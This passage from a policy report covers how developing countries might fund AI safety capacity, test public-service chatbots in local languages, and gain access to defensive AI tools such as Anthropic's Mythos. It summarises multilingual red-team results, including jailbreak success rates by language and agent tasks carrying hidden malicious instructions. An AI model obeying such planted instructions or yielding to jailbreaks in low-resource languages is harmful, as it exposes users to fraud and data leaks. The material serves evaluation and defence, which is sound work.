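Britain has a separate institute, AISI, with a budget far beyond what most developing countries could match. Dias reports that the government allocated it $65 million in 2025, compared with $82 million for the American institute, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. Initial allocations for AI "trust and safety" were about $7 million in Brazil and $2 million in India. AISI's budget pays for work such as the Zero Energy simulation, but a state that only needs to know the result can read about it for free.

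Even on a small budget, a separate institute can set its own pay scale and give foreign institutes a clear point of contact. But it also needs a director, an office and accountants before it can test anything, and its staff may be far from the people who install patches. A country can take part in international work without a large budget. Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Dias, and Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that it is working on an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and others. Yet The Standard reports that Kenya's 2026/27 budget contains no specific funding for AI, although Capital FM says the national AI strategy would need about 152 billion shillings, or more than $1 billion, over five years.

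India has tried something closer to a university network. In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute organised as a hub, with universities and other partners taking on projects. Dias counts India among the countries with a dedicated institute or agency, but *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argues that India still needs one. The two may be defining an institute differently. The article calls for an organisation that tests models for risk and develops the science of measuring them, and a hub that distributes projects may do little testing of its own.

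Universities have linguists, computer scientists and students who speak the country's languages, and a government can pay them by the project. In Kenya, the vice-chancellor of Daystar University has urged the government to bring private universities into AI research because they have the expertise and infrastructure, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. But a professor is unlikely to take an urgent call at night, and may want to publish a weakness that the ministry needs to keep secret until it has a patch.

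A network also depends on the government paying on time. The IndiaAI Mission, the national programme that funds the institute's projects, has an approved budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), or more than $1 billion. *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) calculates that the government released under 4% of it in the first two years. A laboratory that waits a year for its grant may lose the researchers it hired for the work. How the budget is divided also matters. Computing capacity takes 44%, according to the Financial Express article *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The $2 million for trust and safety would be roughly 0.2%.

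The remaining option is a unit inside the cyber agency or a regulator. It can start small, as Ghana's national CSIRT did. A new unit inside a CSIRT has the team's contacts and software inventories from its first day. In Kenya, such a unit might sit near the security operations centre at Konza Technopolis, which already monitors threats around the clock with AI-enabled analytics, according to The Standard. The main risk is that urgent incidents take up all the unit's time and leave none for testing. If the unit is inside a regulator, companies may hesitate to describe their weaknesses to an office that can fine them.

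For most developing countries, the best place to start seems to be a unit inside the CSIRT, which can contract universities when a test needs local-language or specialist knowledge. A separate one makes more sense for a country like India or Brazil, which has a large AI market and enough researchers to staff an institute.

### A monthly tracking routine

One analyst can follow developments from free sources in perhaps three working days a month. The first day could go to new test reports from AISI and its American counterpart. For each result, the analyst records the exact version of the model, the test, the success rate, the cost per attempt and whether the safeguards were on. The version matters because a model can improve without changing its name, as Mythos Preview did. Tests run with safeguards off show what the model can do, but not how easily a criminal with an ordinary account could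 get it to do the same.

On the second day, the analyst reads system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. These can run to hundreds of pages, so the analyst might read only the parts on cyberattacks, fraud and languages. Because the company that sells the model also writes the card, the analyst should check its claims against an outside test where one exists, and note what the company did not test. A model that refuses to write a scam letter in English may still write one in Swahili, so if the card gives results only for English, the team could test other languages itself.

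The *International AI Safety Report* comes out too rarely for a monthly check, but the analyst can read it in full once a year for the wider scientific picture. It makes no specific policy recommendations, so the government has to work out what the findings mean for its own systems, and a meeting can help with that. According to The Standard, officials, academics and other stakeholders discussed the 2026 edition's main findings at Daystar University, and an official from the government's ICT security directorate attended.

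On the third day, the analyst writes a one-page memo from the notes. Suppose the July 2026 edition reports AISI's finding that open-weight models now trail closed ones by 4–7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6–10. If a country needs eleven months to obtain a new capability and patch the flaws it finds, the time its systems are exposed rises from 1–5 months to 4–7. In the memo, the analyst gives the new figure, lists the systems that are slowest to patch, and asks a named manager to reply by a certain date. If nothing that month requires action, the analyst can say so in two lines.

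This routine is too slow for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which the CSIRT has to follow daily. It also misses much of what happens in the country, because the free sources focus on a few companies and are mostly in English. A scam in Wolof will show up first in complaints to banks and mobile money companies, so the analyst should ask them for their complaint figures each month.

### What a team of five might cost

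The budget below is for a lower-middle-income country that already has a CSIRT and adds five people to it. The five are a lead, two security engineers who help ministries with patches and incidents, a tester who also does the monthly tracking, and a lawyer with procurement experience. Pay and most of the other figures are illustrative, and an official should replace them with local ones.

| Item | Assumption | US$ a year |
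|---|---|---|
| Team lead | One post | 36,000 |
| Security engineers | Two posts at $30,000 | 60,000 |
| Tester | One post | 24,000 |
| Lawyer | One post | 24,000 |
| Employer's costs | 25% of pay | 36,000 |
| Access to closed models | Small tests of a few models | 10,000 |
| Rented AI chips | One basic chip all year, a powerful set for a week | 21,000 |
| Equipment, software, internet and backup power | Shared office | 19,000 |
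| Training and travel | | 20,000 |
| Translators and outside testers | Short contracts | 30,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | 28,000 |
| **Total** | | **308,000** |

The computing figures draw on prices that Dias collected. Renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, from Google's cloud costs about $500 to $64,000 a month. A large Stanford University project that compared 30 models in 42 scenarios spent $38,001 on access to closed models, so $10,000 should cover a much narrower set of questions, though not a comparison of every model on the market, which the team doesn't need.

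Pay and employer's costs make up most of the total and are its least certain part. Dias describes a persistent brain drain as skilled people leave for richer countries. If the government had to double salaries to keep its engineers, the total would rise to about $506,000. Giving up the week with the powerful chips would save only about $16,500. A ministry that needs to save money would probably do better to leave one of the five posts empty than to fill them all at salaries too low to attract competent engineers.

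At $308,000, the team would cost less than 0.5% of the British institute's 2025 allocation. Whether it is worth the money depends on how much it shortens exposure. In the earlier example, an attack has a 2% chance of happening each month and would cause a loss of $10 million, so each month of exposure has an expected cost of $200,000. The team would pay for itself by shortening the exposure of one such system by just over a month and a half, or of three such systems by about half a month each. If the true monthly chance were 0.2%, the team would have to shorten a single system's exposure by more than fifteen months, which is hardly plausible. The case for funding it would then depend on reducing the risk of the worst losses, or on its work across many systems.

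### Should the money go to electricity first?

A poor country could spend the team's $308,000 budget on other things, such as schooling. A World Bank report describes Rori, an AI maths tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, for about $5 each. At that price, the team's budget would pay for about 61,600 students. The same report finds that in 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. A finance minister could reasonably ask why the country should hire people to read system cards before it has connected those schools to electricity and the internet.

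The *World Development Report 2026* gives this objection some support. It describes three steps, each requiring more money, skills and infrastructure than the last. A country first adopts existing AI tools, then adapts them to its languages, institutions and needs, and may eventually build frontier models itself. The World Bank doesn't consider the last step realistic for most developing countries in the near future. The biggest American AI companies expect to spend over $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone. The report recommends that governments concentrate on reliable electricity, internet access and education, and on "small AI" that does one task cheaply where power and connections are poor. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* makes much the same case.

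*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, published by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argues that high public debt in much of the developing world leaves little room for expensive AI industrial policies. Governments also often fail to measure the full cost of such policies. The think tank recommends adopting AI by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively. This is a strong argument against a national data centre with no planned use, but it has less force against paying five salaries. The warning about hidden costs still applies, because a small office can easily take on the added expense of a board, a new building and an annual conference.

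Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety and security make lasting innovation possible, so countries don't have to choose between safety and development. Their best example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service. They say its institutional backing and robust security reassured users and helped it spread. That is plausible, since people are unlikely to keep money on a phone if they expect it to be stolen. But M-PESA also met a large demand for an easy way to send money, and one example can't show how much of the service's growth came from security. It also provides little evidence on whether a government team, rather than a careful company, has to provide that security.

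Dias concedes more to the objection, accepting that for the poorest countries, hunger and ethnic violence naturally take precedence over testing AI. But she calls it a misconception that assurance hinders adoption. She argues that it can build confidence among people who distrust AI, and ensure that those who already trust it have good reason to. She also recommends starting with inexpensive work, such as checks on how organisations manage their AI.

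The World Bank's own examples may be the best reply, because they show that adapting a tool requires people who can test it. A model built in Britain to sort suspected COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, because the patients were so different. A tool that screens for a diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. The World Bank reports that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients or on the quality or efficiency of care, so a health ministry can seldom rely on someone else's results. A government that buys simple AI tools but spends nothing on testing may therefore end up with tools that don't work in its clinics.

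The Bank's sequence also allows for security work from the start. The Bank warns in its report that attackers can use AI against countries with old computer systems and little capacity to detect incidents. Nayyar told Anadolu that governments primarily need to build the institutional capacity to manage AI's risks. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) lists institutional quality alongside power, connectivity and skills among the gaps that governments should close quickly.

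The objection is therefore a convincing argument against a separate institute in a low-income country, but not against a small team that protects the payroll and tests what the ministries buy. A country without a working CSIRT should build one first, so that someone can receive warnings from abroad. Ministries can pay for much of the testing from project budgets. The budget for a clinic's screening tool, for example, would include a few thousand dollars to test it on local patients. In a state the size of The Gambia, the permanent team might be two engineers inside the CSIRT and a government lawyer who works with them one day a week. Regional partners would share the rest of the work.

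## Testing AI systems in local languages and public services

The safety results that come with an AI product may only show how it behaves in English. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that models produce more harmful content in languages with little digital text, but that standard safety tests rarely measure the difference. A government whose citizens write to it in Swahili or Yoruba therefore has to test the product in those languages, alone or with partners.

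### Why a model can behave worse in another language

A model learns a language from the text its developer collects, and even a widely spoken language may have little usable text. French makes up 4.3% of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Farsi has over 60 million native speakers but few resources for language software, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on little text in a language may misread a question or invent an answer. When asked in a Swahili test what to do if someone hacks a taxpayer's online account, one model explained how to view the account's transactions.

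Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. If most training examples are in English, a model may not recognise the same request in Yoruba. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on weapons and cyberattacks, describes emerging evidence that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English, particularly those with little training data.

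Even a fluent model can get local laws and customs wrong. A chatbot could answer a Tanzanian taxpayer in perfect Swahili but give her Kenya's filing deadline. Test designers make similar mistakes. Canadian graders found that one prompt meant to test respect for copyright made no sense in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's poems have been out of copyright since 2016.

### The international network and its joint tests

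The best evidence on safety across languages comes from a network of government institutes set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, and that the UK became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

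The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, which included results for Swahili and Yoruba. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in the pilot's analysis. Kenya took part in the two larger exercises that followed, alongside Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU. Both of these exercises had a part on language, which the table covers, and a part on cybersecurity.

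| | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Subject | Answers from chat models | Actions by AI agents |
| Languages besides English | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
| Size | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
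| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models |
| Automated graders | One | Two |
| Kenya's work | Graded and analysed the Swahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, graded and analysed the Swahili ones |

Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of the second exercise. Singapore ran the main tests. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to break its own rules). Members used both human and machine translation for over 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. People fluent in each language then marked every answer as acceptable or not, and another AI model did the same. When the two disagreed, the human mark counted.

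On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10–15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In Swahili, the two models' results also differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category.

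Japan repeated the test for its own language. Attempts to make one model ignore its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. Japanese is widely used online, so a government shouldn't assume that models are safe in a language because it is widely written. English was not always the safest language, though. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best-scoring language with one model and about 14 points below with the other.

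Some of the scores measure language ability as much as safety. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. French graders found answers that counted as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood the request. A model that doesn't understand a dangerous request in French may look safe but become less safe as its French improves.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents, AI systems that act through software tools, for example by sending an email or transferring money. The test used simulated tools. Some tasks asked the agent directly to commit fraud or obtain private data. In others the user's request was harmless, but either a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request was vague enough that a careless agent might send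 data to the wrong person. Kenya's ten tasks dealt with fraud, including phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) and impersonation.

Human graders passed an agent if it refused a malicious task, or completed a harmless one without doing damage. The better model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one passed 14% to 35%. In Swahili, they passed about 51% and 20%. On openly malicious tasks in Swahili, the two models together behaved safely only 23% of the time. These rates are lower than those in the chat tests, but the models and tasks were different. Some failures were technical, because a translated task no longer matched the name of the tool it needed.

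Results from so few tasks can look more precise than they are. The better model resisted the hidden instruction in all 13 Swahili fraud tasks that contained one, and the weaker model in none. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the better model's true success rate could still be only about 75%.

### Where automated graders disagreed with people

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so testers would like a model to do the grading. In the second exercise, the automated grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

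An automated grader can agree with people on most answers and still miss many of the harmful ones. Japan published the full counts for one set of 400 prompts, which both models answered. People judged 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The grader missed 59 of these, more than half, even though it agreed with people about whether an answer was acceptable in 93% of cases. It raised no false alarms in this set, though Kenya found some in Swahili.

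The Canadian team, which graded Farsi, found another possible bias. The automated grader flagged a Farsi story in which a hero with an Afghan name defended his town with illegal ammunition, but it didn't flag the same story in English with a hero called Caleb. The language also differed, so the name may not be the cause.

Disagreement was more common with agents. It ranged from 15% to 36% of tasks for one automated grader and from 23% to 41% for the other, whose developer lists English as its only supported language. Telugu, Hindi and Swahili had the highest rates. In Swahili, the graders disagreed with the Kenyan team on about 34% of fraud tasks and 45% of tasks involving private data. They were usually too lenient, and in one case classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

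Adan and colleagues observe that the automated graders were least reliable in languages whose speakers had the least control over the tests. The network ran tests in Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institution took part. The records can't show that this absence caused the grading errors, but more Indian graders at the design stage might have found them earlier.

### How much the language matters

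The joint exercises give good reason to test in local languages, although they don't show that English is always safer. Seah and colleagues found that English had an advantage with the better agent but not with the weaker one. In Swahili, the choice of model changed results by about 30 points, far more than the usual difference between languages. A ministry choosing between two products may therefore learn more by testing both in Swahili than by comparing one product's Swahili with its English.

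These reports don't show which product is safer, because the network kept the results anonymous. The chat models it tested were also old by late 2026, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise, so the results are weak evidence of how today's best models behave in Swahili.

A much smaller study, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), suggests that the problem remains after two more years of multilingual safety training across the industry. It still found a gap when testing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer, so a university or a small government team could repeat it.

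The researchers dropped the 25 copyright requests from their results, which left 75 requests per language. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones, so its lack of skill looked like caution. One program translated the requests and a small AI model graded the answers, so errors by either could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. A ministry could use such a test to decide where to look more closely, but not to approve a product.

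### Testing a public service chatbot

Suppose a tax office has an English chatbot and wants to launch a Swahili version in March. Before testing it, the office should identify the decision that the results will inform. In this case, the head of the office has to decide whether to launch, delay or restrict the Swahili version. France's evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to settle first who the work is for and which results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's summary of its guidance.

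The office then lists the harms the chatbot could cause. A tax clerk, a lawyer, a consumer advocate and a fraud officer from a mobile money company could do this in an afternoon. The chatbot might state the wrong sum or deadline, reveal another person's records, or help a swindler write an official-looking letter. It might also refuse to answer an ordinary question, which could lead someone to miss a deadline. The group ranks the harms by severity, so that a leaked record counts for more than a rude answer.

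Next, local experts write the test cases. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation is not enough, because names, places and cultural references also need to fit. The tax office can take real questions from its call centre, remove personal details, and write them in everyday Swahili, including spelling mistakes and English words. The Canadian team warned that its formal Farsi prompts did not match the way people chat. Translators can then put each question into natural English, so that the Swahili and English sets cover the same harms.

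Each test case needs a note stating the relevant tax rule and what a correct answer must contain. Without it, a grader may pass a confident but wrong answer. Most cases should be ordinary questions, with some from people trying to misuse the chatbot. If all the cases are attempts at misuse, a chatbot that refuses everything will get a perfect score.

The testers run the cases on the finished chatbot, with its instructions, documents and connections to other systems, because testing the underlying model alone would miss problems such as an outdated tax leaflet that the chatbot consults. They use invented taxpayers and record the date, the settings and the exact model version. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models can lose access or face legal threats, so the contract should allow these tests.

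A chatbot may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so testers should repeat at least the most serious cases. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks on some attempts but failed them on others. The uncertainty in its success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five runs seem a reasonable starting point for a chatbot too, although cybersecurity tasks differ from answering users' questions. Testers still need new questions, because repeated runs only give more information about the questions already asked.

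Two people who speak the language then grade every answer without seeing each other's marks or an automated grade. With 500 questions in each language and two minutes per answer, each grader needs about 33 hours. A third person settles disagreements. The graders should also check how often they agree on the answers that at least one of them flagged as unsafe. Suppose each flags 40 of 500 answers, but only 30 are the same. They agree on 96% of all answers, but on only 30 of the 50 that either of them flagged, so their instructions probably need work.

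An automated grader can sort the answers so that people read the most suspicious ones first. Given the Japanese figures, though, people would still have to read the answers it passed. Its results could also understate differences between languages. If 2% of English answers and 8% of Swahili answers are unsafe, and the grader catches every unsafe English answer but only half of the unsafe Swahili ones, the measured gap would be two percentage points instead of six.

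The office should set its threshold before anyone sees the results, or it will face pressure to choose one that the chatbot passes. It might require the rate of unsafe answers to be below 4% even at the top of the margin of error. For the worst harms it may want a limit of zero, but a test can't prove that a rare failure will never happen. If none of 100 privacy questions produces a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. It is safer to design the chatbot so that it cannot open other people's records.

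Finally, the office tests again after every model update, because an update that improves the English answers may make the Swahili ones worse. The contract can require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version running until the test is finished. The office should reuse most of the questions so that results are comparable, but add new ones and keep some secret, because a supplier that knows every question can fix only those answers.

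### How many questions are enough

Suppose the graders find unsafe answers to 10 of 500 English questions (2%) and 40 of 500 Swahili questions (8%). The difference is six percentage points, but another 500 questions would give a somewhat different result. Testers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

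With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates of unsafe answers, and n as the number of questions in each language, the interval is approximately:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For 500 questions this gives 6 ± 2.7 points, or from 3.3 to 8.7. The table shows the same rates with smaller tests.

| Questions per language | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in Swahili | 95% interval for the difference |
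|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 4 | −2.5 to 14.5 points |
| 200 | 4 | 16 | 1.8 to 10.2 points |
| 500 | 10 | 40 | 3.3 to 8.7 points |

With 50 questions, the Swahili version could be anything from slightly safer than the English one to much more dangerous. The formula is also crude when there are only one or four unsafe answers, and a statistician would use a more exact method. With 500 questions, the tax office can be fairly confident that its chatbot is less safe in Swahili. By the same method, the whole interval for the English rate is below the 4% threshold, and the whole interval for the Swahili rate is above it. The office should delay the Swahili version or limit it to a few topics for which staff have written the answers.

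An automated grader that missed half of the unsafe Swahili answers would have reported 20 instead of 40. The interval would then have run from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, and the office might have concluded that there was no clear difference. A larger test would not solve this, because the grader would keep making the same error.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Five hundred questions written by changing the name and the sum in 50 originals provide much less information than 500 different ones. Because each English question has a Swahili version, testers can also compare pairs, which often gives a clearer answer. South Korea made this comparison with the agents. In 50 cases the English version passed and the Korean one failed, while the reverse happened in only 9. If the two languages were equally safe, the two numbers should have been about equal.

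A poor ministry may not be able to afford to test every product in every language with 500 questions. It could start with 50, which is enough to identify a chatbot that fails a third of the time, and continue only if the result is unclear or the possible harm is serious. A chatbot that gives library opening hours needs less testing than one that tells mothers what dose of medicine to give a child.

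### What partners add and what only local testers know

Foreign partners can save a new team months of work on methods. Singapore supplied the grading guide for the language tests and ran the tests on its Moonshot toolkit. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and keep records. A small team can follow this guide without joining the network, though it may need help from someone who knows the common mistakes from experience.

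Model access is harder to replace. A ministry can test a chatbot on sale in its own country, but only the developer can give it access to a model before release or to the internal workings of a closed model. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that none of the five that compared model performance documented either kind of access. Those five projects produced their evidence after the companies had decided to release the models. Outsiders may get earlier access through partnerships in which they help a company attack its own systems.

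Computing power matters less for testing AI systems than for building them. A ministry can test a supplier's chatbot by sending questions to computers the supplier already runs. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of time on advanced chips for one study of speech recognition. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade chip, but the African partners collected images and did not design the evaluation. Adan and colleagues conclude that the African sites lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the study, rather than hardware.

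Local testers know things that a partner can't look up online, such as which office people fear, how a swindler in Mombasa would introduce himself, and when a polite Swahili answer is really a refusal. The automated grader in the second exercise missed a refusal that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". Local staff also know which errors would hurt people most under national law. A foreign expert can learn some of this by asking, but only if they know what to ask. The ten fraud tasks in the third exercise, which came from Kenya, were the only tasks in the three multilingual safety projects Adan and colleagues studied that started from risks defined in Africa.

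Kenya's part in the exercises grew, but as far as the published records show, it still did not run the models. Other institutes ran its tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that a country in this position has contributed to an evaluation without gaining the means to repeat one. They want participants to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of each exercise. The records don't show whether Kenya asked for a larger role. A lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada, a rich country, did not run the models either.

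A government invited to a joint exercise could ask to run its own tasks and keep a copy of every answer in its language, in return for its translators' time. Its graders could use the answers to check the automated marks themselves. Running the tasks would teach its engineers how to repeat the test when the model changes, which the tax office will have to do long after the joint exercise ends.

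## Obtaining defensive tools and early warnings from AI companies

A ministry that has tested its chatbot still has to protect the computers around it, and the strongest tools for finding software flaws belong to a few AI companies. In April 2026 one of them, the American company Anthropic, decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave the model only to organisations it had chosen, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Kim's advice assumes that working closely with such a company makes a country safer, and Glasswing's first months provide some evidence on whether it does.

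### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

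The partners used the model to search their own code. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

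On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The first group was mainly large technology and security companies, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026), and the second added power, water, healthcare and more telecommunications operators. Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

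Anthropic did not name the countries. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* repeats an incomplete list of 14 countries from the Financial Times. India is the only developing country on it. The others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and eight European states.

Even India's access was uncertain. On 7 June, The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) named four government bodies that were "understood to have received access", including CERT-In, the national incident response team. In July, Aryan's *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (2026) reported that US restrictions on foreign users had since halted their access. But ten days before that report, India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, had described the talks with American officials as if access had yet to begin, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's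 AI model* (2026). The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reports that CERT-In had Mythos by October. By then, the first American partners had been using it for about half a year.

### Should a company decide who is protected first?

Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian analyst, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that selective access lets some countries examine a dangerous capability before it spreads, while others can only react afterwards. Countries outside the programme get less information and time. They also have little say in what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable, although their institutions may be the least able to cope with a shock.

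Anthropic restricted access mainly because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model, which can find flaws for attackers as well as defenders. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and it wanted defenders to use that time. Its head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, was still making this argument at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in October, according to bangkokbiznews' *Anthropic ย้ำรัฐต้องมีกฎคุมเอไอ หวั่นภัยไซเบอร์กระทบความเชื่อมั่นระบบการเงิน* (2026). He said defenders still had an advantage because users had to verify their identity before using some capabilities, and he called for urgent joint work over the next 12 months.

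This is a good argument for some restriction, and it applies to poor countries too. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have used it immediately against ministries that take months to install a patch. Those ministries would probably have been worse off than they were outside the programme.

It is much weaker as an argument for letting Anthropic choose the members. The company says it worked on the June expansion with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. That list doesn't include the countries that were waiting. Sellitto himself told the October meeting that voluntary measures by companies were not enough for catastrophic risks and that governments needed enforceable rules.

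The 100 million figure also favours large markets. An attack that stopped every public salary in The Gambia would affect fewer than three million people. The rule has a sensible basis, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, Gambian offices that install the update are protected too. But it leaves out software that only one small country uses. Anthropic could have reserved some places for national CSIRTs, or considered the share of a country's population that would be affected as well as the number of people.

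How much the excluded countries lost depends on how much better Mythos was than the models they could already use. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls the belief that it finds more flaws than other models "just not true", though his short post gives no test results. AISI's simulations in April showed Mythos Preview ahead of other models at attacking a network, but that is a different task from searching code.

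### The terms since October

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications from a much wider group. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets out the program's conditions.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Review |
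|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Security teams, including government ones, and individual researchers | About a week |
| Red Team Access | The above, plus authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only | Up to a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | Tests of high-risk systems, such as power grids, interbank transfers and government administrative networks | A small group of verified organisations | In depth, together with the US government |

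The tiers differ greatly. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attack challenges, five times each. Without membership, the model's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and 34 succeeded. A CSIRT that wants to test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw may therefore find the lowest tier frustrating. However, these were multistage attacks, and much defensive work is simpler.

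Anthropic can refuse a government for reasons the government cannot change. It considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model to other uses or compel the applicant to share it. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police, which could affect a CSIRT inside a security ministry. With some exceptions, members must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access later.

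Members can run the model on their own code and systems, but need separate approval to run it on a customer's. This matters especially to a national CSIRT, which normally protects other ministries and should ask in writing whether they count as customers. If they do, the CSIRT can apply to run a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the ministries receive only a report or corrected code.

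An official comparing this programme with those of OpenAI and Google should ask each company the same questions. Can a foreign government body apply, and does another government have to approve it? May that body work on other ministries' systems? What data does the company keep, and for how long? How much notice does it give before ending access? Getting the answers in writing also lets a small ministry show one company that a competitor offers better terms.

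### Patches from vendors and tools anyone can use

Most small states will probably gain more from other organisations' access to models like Mythos than from their own. When Microsoft or Mozilla uses Mythos to find a software flaw and publishes a fix, every ministry that installs the update benefits without having to apply for access.

Many fixes depend on several organizations before they reach the people who need them. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to host a convincing fake bank website. The library's maintainers fixed it, but a ministry's router may stay vulnerable until its manufacturer includes the new version in an update and somebody installs it. If the manufacturer no longer supports that model, the router will never get the fix.

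Vendor patches also don't cover software that no vendor in the programme maintains. A local contractor may have written the customs system fifteen years ago for one government, so nobody at Microsoft or Cisco will look for flaws in it. A land registry whose supplier went bankrupt has the same problem. Patches don't correct mistakes in how a ministry set up its network either, such as an administrator account that everyone in the office shares.

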